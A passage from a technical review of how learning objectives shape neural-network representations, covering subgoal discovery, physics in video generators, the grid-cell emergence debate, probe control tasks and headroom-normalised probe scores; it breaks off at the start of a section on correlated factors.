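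One world was a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. An expert took the shortest route through the colours in a set order. The orders combined four fixed pairs of colours, and each pair counted as one subgoal. In the other world, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach coloured areas by controlling its eight joints. In both worlds, a subgoal is a high-level abstraction because it summarises many separate movements.

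Linear probes predicted the current subgoal from the grid network's activity at a single moment. They were right about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle onward, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. Perfect accuracy is impossible because the expert's first moves toward a subgoal don't always show which one it is heading for. The probability assigned to the correct subgoal rose as the expert's moves gave more evidence of its destination.

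A probe cannot show whether the network uses this information, so Kobayashi and colleagues also intervened. For each subgoal they trained a matrix U that changes the activity e in one layer while the rest of the network stays fixed:

e ← e + Ue

The researchers then switched on the matrices one after another to make the networks carry out new tasks. In the grid, training tasks had at most six colours and the new task had twelve, in an unfamiliar order. The networks completed the new tasks at a high rate in both worlds, especially when the researchers made the change near the middle layer. This is stronger evidence than the probe because a simple change to the representation produced a sequence of suitable actions. But the researchers had used subgoal labels to train the matrices and to decide when to switch them.

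### Finding the subgoals without labels

To remove the labels, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a second network to control the first. It reads a complete recording and proposes a code z̃(t) at each step, which it turns into a matrix like U. A gate β(t) between 0 and 1 determines how much of the previous code to keep:

z(t) = β(t) z̃(t) + (1 − β(t)) z(t−1)

The old code remains when β is near 0, and the new code replaces it when β is near 1. Training rewards codes that help predict the expert's actions and penalises codes that carry too much information.

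The gate learned to open almost exactly when the expert changed subgoals, but only when the first network had already learned to predict actions and its weights were then fixed. When the researchers trained both networks together, the gate usually opened only once, at the very start. The loss was the same in both cases, so whether the concept appeared depended on the order of training as well as on the objective.

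The last step was reinforcement learning with a single reward for completing the whole sequence. Ordinary methods vary one action at a time. When they started from the pretrained network, random attempts succeeded about once in a million, and the methods had not learned the task after a million episodes. The new method, internal reinforcement learning, chooses a code and keeps it until the gate opens. The grid task has six subgoals, each one of four kinds. If each code reliably led to its subgoal, random choices would succeed about once in 4^6 = 4,096 attempts.

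Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both worlds, but versions without a working gate or with jointly trained networks failed. Individual codes, however, were unreliable. In one robot test, inserting a code for a chosen colour partway through a journey raised the rate of reaching that colour from 23% to 36%.

These results show that a network can learn to represent unlabelled goals by predicting actions, but not that it would learn the same goals without the experts. The experts walked from colour to colour because the researchers had set those tasks, so their movements revealed the goals, much as skilled actions revealed the bit to Pendharkar's network.

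Networks formed better subgoal representations when they had the additional objective of predicting the next observation. When this objective had a very small weight, some networks failed completely. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that these failures were specific to their grid world.

### Video generators and the laws of motion

Other experiments evaluate video generators by the videos they produce. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from videos, on simulated balls that moved steadily, collided or fell along a curve. To predict a video, the model receives the first few frames, starts with noise in place of the rest, and removes the noise step by step.

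For steady motion, the researchers measured the error in the ball's velocity. The largest generator in the main comparison, trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012 at speeds and sizes like those in training, compared with 0.010 when velocity is measured from a perfect video. At speeds or sizes outside the training range, the error was 0.427, and neither more videos nor larger networks reliably reduced it.

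Kang and colleagues concluded that the generators copied the most similar training example instead of learning a general law. For instance, after training on videos of fast balls and their mirror images, a generator could make a slow ball reverse direction. When no training example matched in every respect, colour had the most influence, followed by size, velocity and shape. A generator trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball.

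New combinations of objects were easier to predict than new speeds. Each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. As training grew from 6 combinations and 600,000 videos to 60 combinations and 6 million videos, the share of implausible videos for unseen combinations fell from 67% to 10%. Combinations and videos both increased tenfold, so this comparison cannot separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity.

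### A later explanation for failures on collisions

Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026), in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, found that a generator may also fail when it has to work out events in order. It has to do this for five balls in a box, because each collision affects the later ones. With a single ball, which only bounces off the walls, one formula gives the position at any time.

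The researchers varied the length of the videos and measured whether the motion was locally correct. For each generated frame, they took the ball positions and velocities from five frames earlier, ran the true simulator forward, and compared the result with the frame. This keeps small errors that have built up since the start from counting against the generator.

With five balls, a generator that denoised all the frames together became less accurate as the videos got longer, while one that generated the frames in sequence stayed almost as accurate. With one ball, the two generators were almost equally accurate at every length. So the difficulty came from chains of collisions, not from video length alone.

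Both generators learned by removing noise and used the same basic architecture, so the gap came from the order in which they performed the computation. Increasing the number of layers from 10 to 30 also helped, more than widening a 30-layer network from 640 to 1,536 units. Adding noise-removal steps stopped helping at around 50.

This last result is surprising because each step runs the network again. Diaz Chao and colleagues explain it with a proof. Let w(t) be a noisy version of the future frames, σ the amount of noise, and s the score, which is the direction in which a video becomes more probable. If the opening frames allow only one future w(0), then

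w(0) = (σ² s + w(t)) / √(1 − σ²)

A network that computes s exactly therefore computes the whole future in a single run, and repeating the run adds no new steps to the calculation. But a network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence, while a chain of collisions can be as long as the video. Such a network must eventually fail if some problems cannot be split efficiently into parallel parts, which is a standard but unproven assumption in computer science.

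Too few sequential steps could explain only some of the earlier failures. Kang and colleagues' generators failed even on a single ball moving steadily when its speed was unfamiliar, and that motion involves no chain of events. This still looks like a failure to learn a general rule. For scenes with many collisions, an experimenter should check that the network has enough sequential steps before blaming its objective.

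*Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark that tests existing video generators on gravity, momentum and other laws, found a related weakness. The generators did better when a scene involved one law than when the result of one law became the starting point for another. They also did worse on real videos than on simulated ones. Because the generators also differ in training data and architecture, the benchmark cannot show what causes the weakness.

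### What each objective gives a network a reason to keep

Predicting the world well and acting well in it can require different information, as *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) states in general terms. Pendharkar's bit is an exact example. When its next value is a coin flip, pictures with the bit on and off lead to the same distribution of futures, so a representation can merge them without making prediction any worse. But an agent has to tell them apart because they call for different actions.

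The table applies the same reasoning to the tower of blocks. The last column gives predictions that an experimenter could test.

| Objective | A feature lowers the loss if it | Likely result for the tower |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Changes many pixels in the current picture | Keeps the blocks' positions and the grain of the table, but has no need to compute stability |
| Predicting future pixels | Helps to predict many later pixels | Favours stability only weakly, since it removes about 5% of the uncertainty about the final scene |
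| Latent prediction | Has a predictable future | Can keep stability and drop the landing positions, but a fixed background or a turning fan may take its place |
| Contrastive prediction | Helps to tell the true future from other futures | May rely on the grain of the table if every episode has a different table |
| Predicting actions | Helps to predict what the agent does | Keeps stability if a skilled agent is protecting the tower, but not if the agent pushes at random |
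| Predicting reward | Helps to predict the reward | Keeps stability if the reward depends on the fall, and may drop almost everything else |

Kim points out that passively observing events does not, without further assumptions, determine what would have happened under a different action. If nobody removes a block during training, for example, a network could learn to predict every fall correctly without learning that removing the top block would keep some towers standing. To test whether it has learned this, the experimenter has to let an agent remove blocks, or change the tower in the simulator and compare the network's prediction with the new outcome.

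## Grid cells and whether the objective produced them

Training a network to report something requires choosing a format for the right answer. An experimenter can train a network to report an animal's position as two coordinates, or as the activity of hundreds of simulated cells that each respond to a place. Neuroscientists have argued since 2022 over whether a well-known result came from the task of tracking position or from this choice of format.

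### Grid cells and path integration

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a part of the mammalian brain that exchanges signals with the hippocampus. As a rat moves around a room, each grid cell becomes active at many places, which form a regular lattice of triangles. Researchers call the lattice hexagonal because every point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, all lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which becomes active at one or several places without a regular pattern.

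Path integration means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why grid cells suit this task. If each location had its own place cell, the active cell and the next step would determine which cell should come next, but the brain would need a cell for every location. Cells that each respond to several scattered places can cover more ground, but then the active cell and the step no longer determine the next cell. They do within a module of grid cells, because the cells' lattices are shifted copies of one another. A step north from any active place of one cell therefore leads to an active place of the same second cell. A single module's activity is the same at every repeat of its lattice, so several modules are needed to distinguish those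 locations.

### The networks trained from 2018 on

If grid cells are a good solution to path integration, training a network on path integration might produce them. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output an animal's two coordinates from the animal's speed and direction. The objective also penalised large weights and high activity. Some units became active on a lattice that was rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in a triangular or hexagonal one, whereas real grid cells usually keep their triangular lattice in a square room. In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in a larger network trained to output the activity of simulated place cells.

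Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that the units Banino's group had reported scored no higher on a measure of grid structure than smoothed random noise. Their own recurrent network formed regular hexagonal lattices. They then varied two choices in three architectures and found the same pattern in all three.

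| Simulated place cells in the target | Constraint | Pattern in the hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, with no inhibition | None | Square lattice |
| Active in the centre, inhibited in a ring around it | None | Irregular and only roughly periodic |
| Active in the centre, inhibited in a ring around it | No negative activity or weights | Hexagonal lattice |

One of the three architectures did no path integration. *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* (Dordek et al., 2016) had introduced it, feeding place-cell activity directly into a single layer. The comparison therefore already contained strong evidence against crediting the path-integration task for the hexagons. They appeared without path integration, and the networks that did path-integrate formed none without the constraint on negative activity.

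### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often a network trained on path integration forms grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. They varied the recurrent architecture, the activation function, the optimiser, the dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the starting weights, the weight penalty and the seed. They also compared five formats for the position that the network had to report:

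- Cartesian coordinates.
- Polar coordinates, meaning a distance and an angle.
- Gaussian place cells, whose activity falls off from a centre as a bell curve.
- Difference-of-Gaussians cells, which subtract a wider bell curve from a narrower one and so have an inhibitory ring.
- Difference-of-softmaxes cells, which also subtract a wider curve, but first scale the two curves so that each has the same total across all cells.

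The researchers could not try every combination of settings, so they concentrated on those close to ones that had produced grid cells before. This made grid-like units easier to find.

Their criterion for grid-like units was lenient too. A network counted as solving the task if its position error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly grid-like if even one unit passed a threshold on the grid score. This score is high when a unit's activity map matches itself after being rotated by 60 degrees and matches poorly at angles in between. Some maps with triangular symmetry but no repeating lattice also score well, so the count is an upper bound.

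Nearly 90% of the networks learned to track position, and about 10% of those had grid-like activity, according to *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), a news release from the McGovern Institute, where Fiete works.

The 10% depends on the mix of settings tested, so it is not the probability that path integration produces grid cells. The results for each target format are more informative. Networks learned the task with all five formats, but those with Cartesian, polar or Gaussian targets did not form grid cells. Difference-of-softmaxes targets could produce them, and difference-of-Gaussians targets did so very rarely.

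Schaeffer and colleagues also took the training target that best produced grid cells and made it more like real place cells. They gave each cell several active places instead of one and let the widths of those places vary from 6 centimetres to a metre. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grid cells disappeared.

### How the target supplies the hexagons

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, had built on Dordek's work to explain why the target matters so much. The network's last step is linear, so its hidden units have to contain patterns from which weighted sums can reproduce the target. The most useful patterns are those that account for most of the target's variation. If p(x) is a target cell's activity at position x, these patterns are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

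Σ(x, x′) = average over target cells of p(x) p(x′)

When all target cells have the same shape and cover the arena evenly, Σ depends only on the displacement between x and x′. Its eigenvectors are then waves across the arena, and the importance of each wave is the square of its strength in one target cell. For a difference-of-softmaxes cell with centre width σ(E) and ring width σ(I), the strength of a wave of length λ is, up to a constant,

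exp(−σ(E)² k²/2) − exp(−σ(I)² k²/2), with k = 2π/λ

A plain Gaussian cell has only the first term. Suppose the widths are 12 and 24 centimetres.

| Wavelength | Strength in a Gaussian cell | Strength in a difference-of-softmaxes cell |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, no variation | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 cm | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| 78 cm | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 40 cm | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 25 cm | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The Gaussian target favours the flat pattern and the longest waves, so it has no preferred spacing. Subtracting the second curve removes the long waves and leaves a band of wavelengths centred on 78 centimetres. Doubling the widths of both curves would double that wavelength. The experimenter therefore sets the grid's spacing when choosing the target. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the spacing in trained networks rose with the width of the target cells.

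The scaling of the two curves also matters. Several of the earlier papers described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, in which the wider curve has the larger total and the flat pattern dominates. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code behind those papers used softmaxes instead. When they trained networks on the target the papers described, no grids formed.

The ban on negative activity favours hexagons, whereas the band alone does not, because waves of the same length are equally useful whatever their direction. Adding three equal waves whose directions are 60 degrees apart gives a hexagonal pattern with peaks of 3 and troughs of only −1.5. Two waves at right angles give a square pattern with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2. Removing the negative values therefore changes the hexagonal pattern less, relative to the height of its peaks. With the widths above, the hexagonal pattern's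 peaks would be about 91 centimetres apart.

This calculation does not use velocity. The hexagons follow from the shape of the target cells and the constraint on activity, so a network that never moves can form them.

### The reply and the rebuttal

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that the new results agreed with their theory. They argued that grid cells emerge robustly, but only when the theory predicts them. This is a fair defence against the charge of fragility, because networks trained without an inhibitory ring can't refute a theory that requires one. The short summary of Sorscher and colleagues' main article does call the ring essential. But the article's list of highlights credits path integration and non-negative activity without mentioning the ring, which would give readers a much broader claim than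 the theory supports.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that they had never objected to tuning as such. They objected to researchers designing a target to produce grid cells and then presenting the grid cells as a natural result of path integration. They also disputed how well the theory describes trained networks:

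- The reply reported robust grids for target widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Over a range of 8 to 20 centimetres, the grids were highly sensitive to the width, even in networks enlarged from 1,024 to 4,096 units to match the reply.
- Most networks with difference-of-Gaussians targets formed no lattice, even in the range where the theory allows one. In a dense search of 1,086 runs, only one did better than networks with the softmax target, and two runs with identical settings but different seeds did poorly.
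- Banning negative activity raised the scores for hexagonal lattices, but it raised the scores for square ones by more.

Sorscher's group had also released code that produced square lattices from Gaussian targets. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices depended on a high dropout rate, a high learning rate and a particular optimiser. They reported in a conference poster that removing the dropout lowered the loss but eliminated the lattices, which had been credited to the objective.

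The theory therefore seems right about what a target must contain for a lattice to form, but a target that meets this condition does not always produce one. The two groups still disagree about how narrow the successful range is. Both groups' experiments show that path integration alone is not enough, so their disagreement has little bearing on the original attribution.

### What path integration does contribute

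Dorrell and Whittington's 2026 review is more favourable to path integration. They argue that most of the grid-cell pattern follows from a combination of three requirements. The brain must be able to update the code from movement, the code must distinguish positions accurately, and it must respect biological limits, such as neural activity being limited and never negative.

They write the first requirement as

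g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

Here g(x) is the representation of position x, and W(Δx) is a matrix that depends on the movement but not on the starting point. For accuracy, they compare a linear objective with a nonlinear one. The linear objective keeps rewarding the network for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. The nonlinear objective gives each pair of positions a penalty of exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their representations. With σ = 1, increasing d from 0 to 1 lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.61, while increasing it from 3 to 4 lowers the penalty by only about 0.01. In the best code, the neurons therefore separate positions that would otherwise be confused.

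When neurons are scarce, the best codes are as follows.

| Objective for accuracy | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered active places | Several modules of grid cells |

When neurons are plentiful, place cells are best in all four cases.

Path integration also affects how the lattices are oriented relative to each other. Models that use the difference-of-Gaussians target without path integration form two groups of lattices, rotated by 30 degrees from each other, which real modules don't do. Adding path integration aligns the lattices. In these models the hexagons come from the target and the alignment comes from the task, so whether the objective "produced grid cells" depends on which property is meant.

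Even this does not show that the networks use their grid cells to track position. The review describes studies of standard recurrent networks in which units active in parallel bands tracked position, and the networks could path-integrate without the grid cells. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* presents a model that path-integrates but has no grid cells, and concludes that learning them requires extra tasks or constraints.

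Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that produce the most demanding result, in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution. One is their own, and the other, by Schaeffer's group, uses the same nonlinear objective. The second model has no place-cell target, which removes the main complaint about the earlier networks. But both groups knew what grid cells looked like when they chose their objectives. No model of this kind yet explains cells that respond to a grid of places only when the animal faces a particular direction.

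### Why a brain model can tolerate tuning

Dorrell and Whittington consider sensitivity to parameters "clearly not fatal", since the brain could use the parameters that work. They think the training target is a bigger problem, because a plain Gaussian fits real place cells better than a Gaussian with an inhibitory ring.

One of the review's referees at the journal *eLife* argued that researchers cannot draw strong conclusions about the function of grid cells if they look for it while also adjusting parameters until grid cells appear. Dorrell and Whittington rejected the sharp division between finding a function and fitting parameters. They replied that a theory that works only for some parameter values is correct only in that range, and that parameter sweeps are a matter of good "hygiene". They agreed with the referees that they had overstated the experimental evidence linking grid cells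 to path integration.

Their defence of tuning works for a model of the brain, because evolution and development could have set the values, but it does not apply to a test of what a learning objective can discover. Such a test must show whether the objective leads to a concept when nobody steers the settings towards it. If the experimenter has to search for a setting that produces the concept, that setting contains information about the concept, much as a caption does.

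### Choosing settings after seeing the result

Trying many settings and reporting only the successes can make a rare result look typical. Suppose each of 20 independently chosen settings has a 10% chance of producing a grid-like unit. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If an experimenter publishes only a successful setting, readers won't see that most of the settings probably failed.

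The remedy is to test a range of settings and report every run, including how many networks solved the task without forming the concept. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), for example, the network described in most detail had 58 grid-like units, but the average across ten seeds was 30.0, with a standard deviation of 19.2. The number of place-like units varied much less, averaging 299.4 with a standard deviation of 4.9. Lowering the grid score threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 increased the count of grid-like units in the main analysis from 58 to 542, so choosing the threshold after looking at the units could make them seem either rare or common.

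An experimenter should also change the target while keeping the task the same. In the tower world, a network might learn to predict the scene after the tower has had time to fall. The target could be the height of the tallest remaining stack, which nearly reveals whether the tower fell, or a picture of the final scene, which shows the same event without singling out that fact. If a probe finds stability only in networks trained on the height, the result is mostly due to the choice of target. The experimenter can detect some of this before training by computing the leading eigenvectors of the target, as in the theory of grid cells, and checking whether stability is already among them.

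Training on inputs that lack the information needed for the task is just as useful. Dordek's single layer received no information about movement and still formed hexagonal patterns. A comparable test for the tower would keep the target but replace the opening frames with frames from unrelated episodes. Any apparent representation of stability that remained could not have come from learning to predict the fall.

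The last check uses properties that played no part in choosing the setup. Networks selected for hexagonal units did badly because almost all of those that Schaeffer and colleagues examined formed a single module. Older models, in which researchers set the connections between cells by hand, did better. They predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relation to each other across environments and during sleep, which later experiments confirmed. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who commented on the dispute for the McGovern Institute, also distinguished between reproducing known results and predicting new ones. A new prediction is a stronger test because a network with many parameters can easily reproduce a known result.

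Even a test that seems independent can mislead. Nayebi and colleagues had reported that networks of this kind predict recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice do. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the networks that predicted best also tended to have activity spread over more dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio. A linear fit has more patterns to combine in such a network and may succeed for that reason alone. They cautioned that the correlation was not yet strong evidence. Experimenters can still guard against the problem by comparing networks with similar participation ratios.

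The second world, with weights on a beam, allows this kind of test for the tower. The experimenter can do the tuning in the tower world, then fix the settings, probe, success threshold and number of seeds before training any network on the beam.

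## Scoring a representation against known concepts

To set a success threshold before training, an experimenter has to know how to interpret a score. Suppose a probe uses a network's representation of the opening picture to predict whether the tower will fall, and it is right 89% of the time. Whether this is a strong result depends on how much of the task the probe learned itself and how well a simpler method would have done with the same pictures.

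### When the probe learns the task itself

The experimenter trains the probe on labelled towers, so a powerful probe can learn the stability rule itself. If an encoder only copies the five offsets, a large network used as a probe on its output could still come close to the oracle's 95%. A linear probe could not, because it compares a weighted sum of the offsets with a single threshold, which can pick out towers that lean too far right but not also those that lean too far left. If a linear probe succeeds on a trained encoder, the encoder has probably done most of the computation needed to determine stability.

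In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. The real task was to predict the word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

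| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and was far better at memorising, so its extra accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

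Selectivity also complicated a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2 on parts of speech using ELMo's first layer and 96.6 using its second, but selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4) than for the first (26.0). The probe may have scored higher on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify from that layer.

A control task for the tower needs a feature that recurs across towers, as words recur across sentences. If each of the 59,049 towers had its own random label, memorising the training towers would not help a probe label new ones. The experimenter could instead give a random label to each of the 81 combinations of the two lowest offsets. Each combination occurs in 729 towers, so a probe can memorise its label on some of them and apply it to the rest. A probe that easily learns these arbitrary labels could probably learn much of the stability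 rule too.

Hewitt and Liang assumed that success on random labels could only come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by repeating a control task on a model with random weights. Accuracy dropped substantially, so it depends on the representation as well. The same would happen with the tower if an encoder discarded the two lowest offsets. No probe could learn the random labels from its output, so every probe would look selective.

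*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is trivial. A lookup table solves it as well as possible without learning any parameters, by returning each word's tag from the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. This number grows when a probe needs many examples or a complicated rule, so the experimenter doesn't have to tune the probe for selectivity. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline. They seem more useful for choosing between probes on one representation than for comparing representations.

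### When the input gives the answer away

Even a very selective probe can score well just because the question is easy. Suppose the experimenter samples towers without balancing the four groups, and local stability (whether each block would balance on the one beneath it) predicts whether a tower falls with 80% accuracy. A probe could then score 0.80 on an encoder that represents nothing about the tower as a whole.

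Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score reachable from a set of simple inputs that the experimenter names in advance. The ceiling is the best score reachable from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

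For the tower, the floor is 0.80, the ceiling is the oracle's 0.95 and the probe scores 0.89:

U = (0.89 − 0.80) / (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.09 / 0.15 = 0.60

The network achieved 60% of the possible improvement over local stability. In the balanced version of the world, local stability does no better than guessing, so the floor is 0.50 and the same score of 0.89 gives a U of 0.87.

Normalising also removes the effect of the random draughts. A probe that agrees with the actual outcome 89% of the time agrees with the stability rule about 93.3% of the time, because the simulator reverses 5% of outcomes. Scoring against the rule also raises the floor to about 83.3% and the ceiling to 100%. The raw score is four points higher for the same network, but U is still 0.60.

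For a numerical target T, Garg uses the share of variance explained, R². If O is the restricted input and I the full input, then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the uncertainty that remains about T once O is known, and E averages it over many cases. No probe on a representation computed from I can score above the ceiling, except by luck on a finite test set. A probe can score below the floor, which makes U negative.

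The floor depends on what the experimenter counts as simple. For the tower, O could contain only the top block's position relative to the bottom one. Adding the local stability of each block can raise the true floor but not lower it. If O contained every offset and the predictor were unrestricted, the floor would equal the ceiling and no probe score could count as evidence. Garg therefore recommends choosing O before looking at any probe scores and, where no choice is obviously right, reporting results for a series of increasingly rich choices.

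### A drop in the score that the data caused

Garg tested the method on a task where both reference points can be calculated exactly. The task is meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same question. Each simulated example has 32 studies of an unknown effect μ. Study i reports an estimate x(i) and a sampling variance σ²(i), which tends to be larger for smaller studies. The true effect also varies between studies, with a hidden variance τ², so x(i) follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²(i) + τ².

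Small transformers received the estimates and sampling variances and learned to predict μ. The best way to combine the studies gives each one a weight of 1/(σ²(i) + τ²), so a network has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. Garg probed for the logarithm of the total weight:

T = log Σ 1/(σ²(i) + τ²)

The restricted input O was the list of sampling variances, so the headroom is what the scatter of the estimates adds. After training, Garg changed the data so that most of the uncertainty came from sampling variance instead of τ². The table shows the results for the largest network.

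| | Data like the training data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered (U) | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The ceiling fell by even more than the raw score did, because the shifted data contain much less information about τ². The network recovered about the same share of the available information, as the increase from 0.78 to 0.82 is smaller than the variation between seeds. Judging by the raw score alone, one would wrongly conclude that the representation had broken down.

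The network's predictions of μ did get worse. Their error rose twelvefold, compared with about sixfold for a reference method that is given τ². Part of this gap is unavoidable, since the network has to estimate τ². The rest may arise because the network still encoded the information but used it badly. U cannot detect such a failure, because it measures only what a probe can recover.

An older method, conditional probing, measures how much the score rises when the probe receives the representation in addition to O. With linear probes, this gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which again suggests damage to the representation. The headroom for linear probes also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and dividing the gain by the headroom gives 0.95 in both conditions.

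U may be too low for a representation that holds new information but has discarded some of what O contains. Dividing the gain by the headroom can also correct this if the probe is given O along with the representation, which restores the discarded information.

U also depends on the probe. It was 0.78 with the exact ceiling and a choice of stronger probes, but about 0.95 when the floor, ceiling and probe score all came from linear models. The linear ceiling was only 0.63 because a linear model cannot extract everything the input contains. A linear U near 1 therefore means that a linear model can extract about as much from the representation as from the input features.

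With a strong enough probe, the encoder that copies the tower's offsets would also reach a U of 1, because it keeps all the information. To test whether an encoder has made stability easier to read, the experimenter should apply the same linear probe to the raw offsets and use the result as the floor.

### When there is too little headroom

Garg proved that headroom can vanish for two different reasons. Let Z be a hidden variable that the network has to infer, such as τ², and X the evidence about it. If T changes by at most L for each unit of change in Z, then

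headroom ≤ E[L² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

When L is close to zero, knowing Z hardly helps to predict T, and the floor rises towards the ceiling. If M is the most that T can change as Z varies, then also

headroom ≤ M² × MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

MI is the mutual information, in nats, between the evidence and the hidden variable Z, given O. When it is close to zero, the evidence reveals little about Z, and the ceiling falls towards the floor. Most of the loss in the meta-analysis was of this second kind.

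In the tower world, if the offsets are so small that 99% of towers are stable, always answering "it stands" is right 94.1% of the time, which leaves only 0.9 points of headroom below the 95% ceiling. If instead half the towers are stable and fog completely hides four out of five, the ceiling falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%. A probe that scores 57% in the fog has then recovered 78% of the headroom, despite its low accuracy.

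U is unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together. With a floor of 0.93 and a ceiling of 0.95, a probe scoring 0.935 has a U of 0.25, and one scoring 0.945 has a U of 0.75. In such cases, Garg compares the raw score directly with the floor. Garg does the same when the estimated floor is well below chance, which happens if a cue that worked in training predicts the wrong label in the test data.

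Errors in the reference points also change U. If the experimenter estimates the tower's ceiling with a trained network and gets 0.92 instead of 0.95, U rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Estimating the floor at 0.75 instead of 0.80 would raise it to 0.70. Both mistakes make the representation look better than it is, and both are easy to make, because a poorly trained predictor scores lower than its input allows. In a toy world, the experimenter can usually calculate the ceiling instead of estimating it.

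Outside toy worlds, the floor alone can change a conclusion. Garg re-examined published probes that predicted the coordinates of places in New York City from the activity of two Llama-2 language models. The probes had R² scores of 0.22 and 0.36, but predictions from short letter sequences in the place names scored 0.33 without any language model. scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, had a raw score of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the model recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

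### Three measures for a whole list of factors

Testing whether a representation separates its factors takes more than a probe for one concept. The experimenter compares all d factors with all m numbers in the representation, called codes, over n samples. Three common measures define success differently.

**MCC**, the mean correlation coefficient, is the average absolute correlation between factors and the codes paired with them. The pairing is one to one and makes the total absolute correlation as high as possible. A score of 1 means that each paired code rises or falls in a straight line with its factor. A variant that uses rank correlation also gives a score of 1 when codes stretch or squeeze their factors without changing the order of the values.

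**R²** is the share of variance in each factor that a linear probe explains from all the codes together, averaged over the factors. A representation scores well if a linear probe can recover every factor, no matter how much the codes mix them.

**DCI disentanglement**, or DCI-D, also trains a probe for each factor, but it scores how much each code contributed. If R(i, j) is the importance of code i for predicting factor j, then

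p(i, j) = R(i, j) / Σₖ R(i, k)

D(i) = 1 − H(p(i)) / log d

H is the entropy, which is highest when a code matters equally for every factor. A code used only for the agent's column scores 1. With two factors, a code with 90% of its importance for the column and 10% for the row scores 0.53. The overall score averages D(i) over the codes, giving more weight to codes with more total importance.

The dot on a plane shows how much the measures can differ. Its coordinates a and b are independent, and u and v are the same coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. The scores below are for unlimited data.

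| Codes | MCC | R² | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u and v | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| a only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In all three cases, R² correctly shows whether the network kept the dot's position. MCC and DCI-D distinguish the first two representations by whether each code stands for one factor, but neither shows that the third has lost b.

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on recovering hidden factors and found that 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. They then tested the measures on encoders of known quality. They drew the factors at random and computed the codes with a formula instead of training encoders, so any misleading score had to come from the measure.

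### Correlated factors

Suppose two factors, z₁ and z₂, have correlation ρ, and an encoder mixes them:

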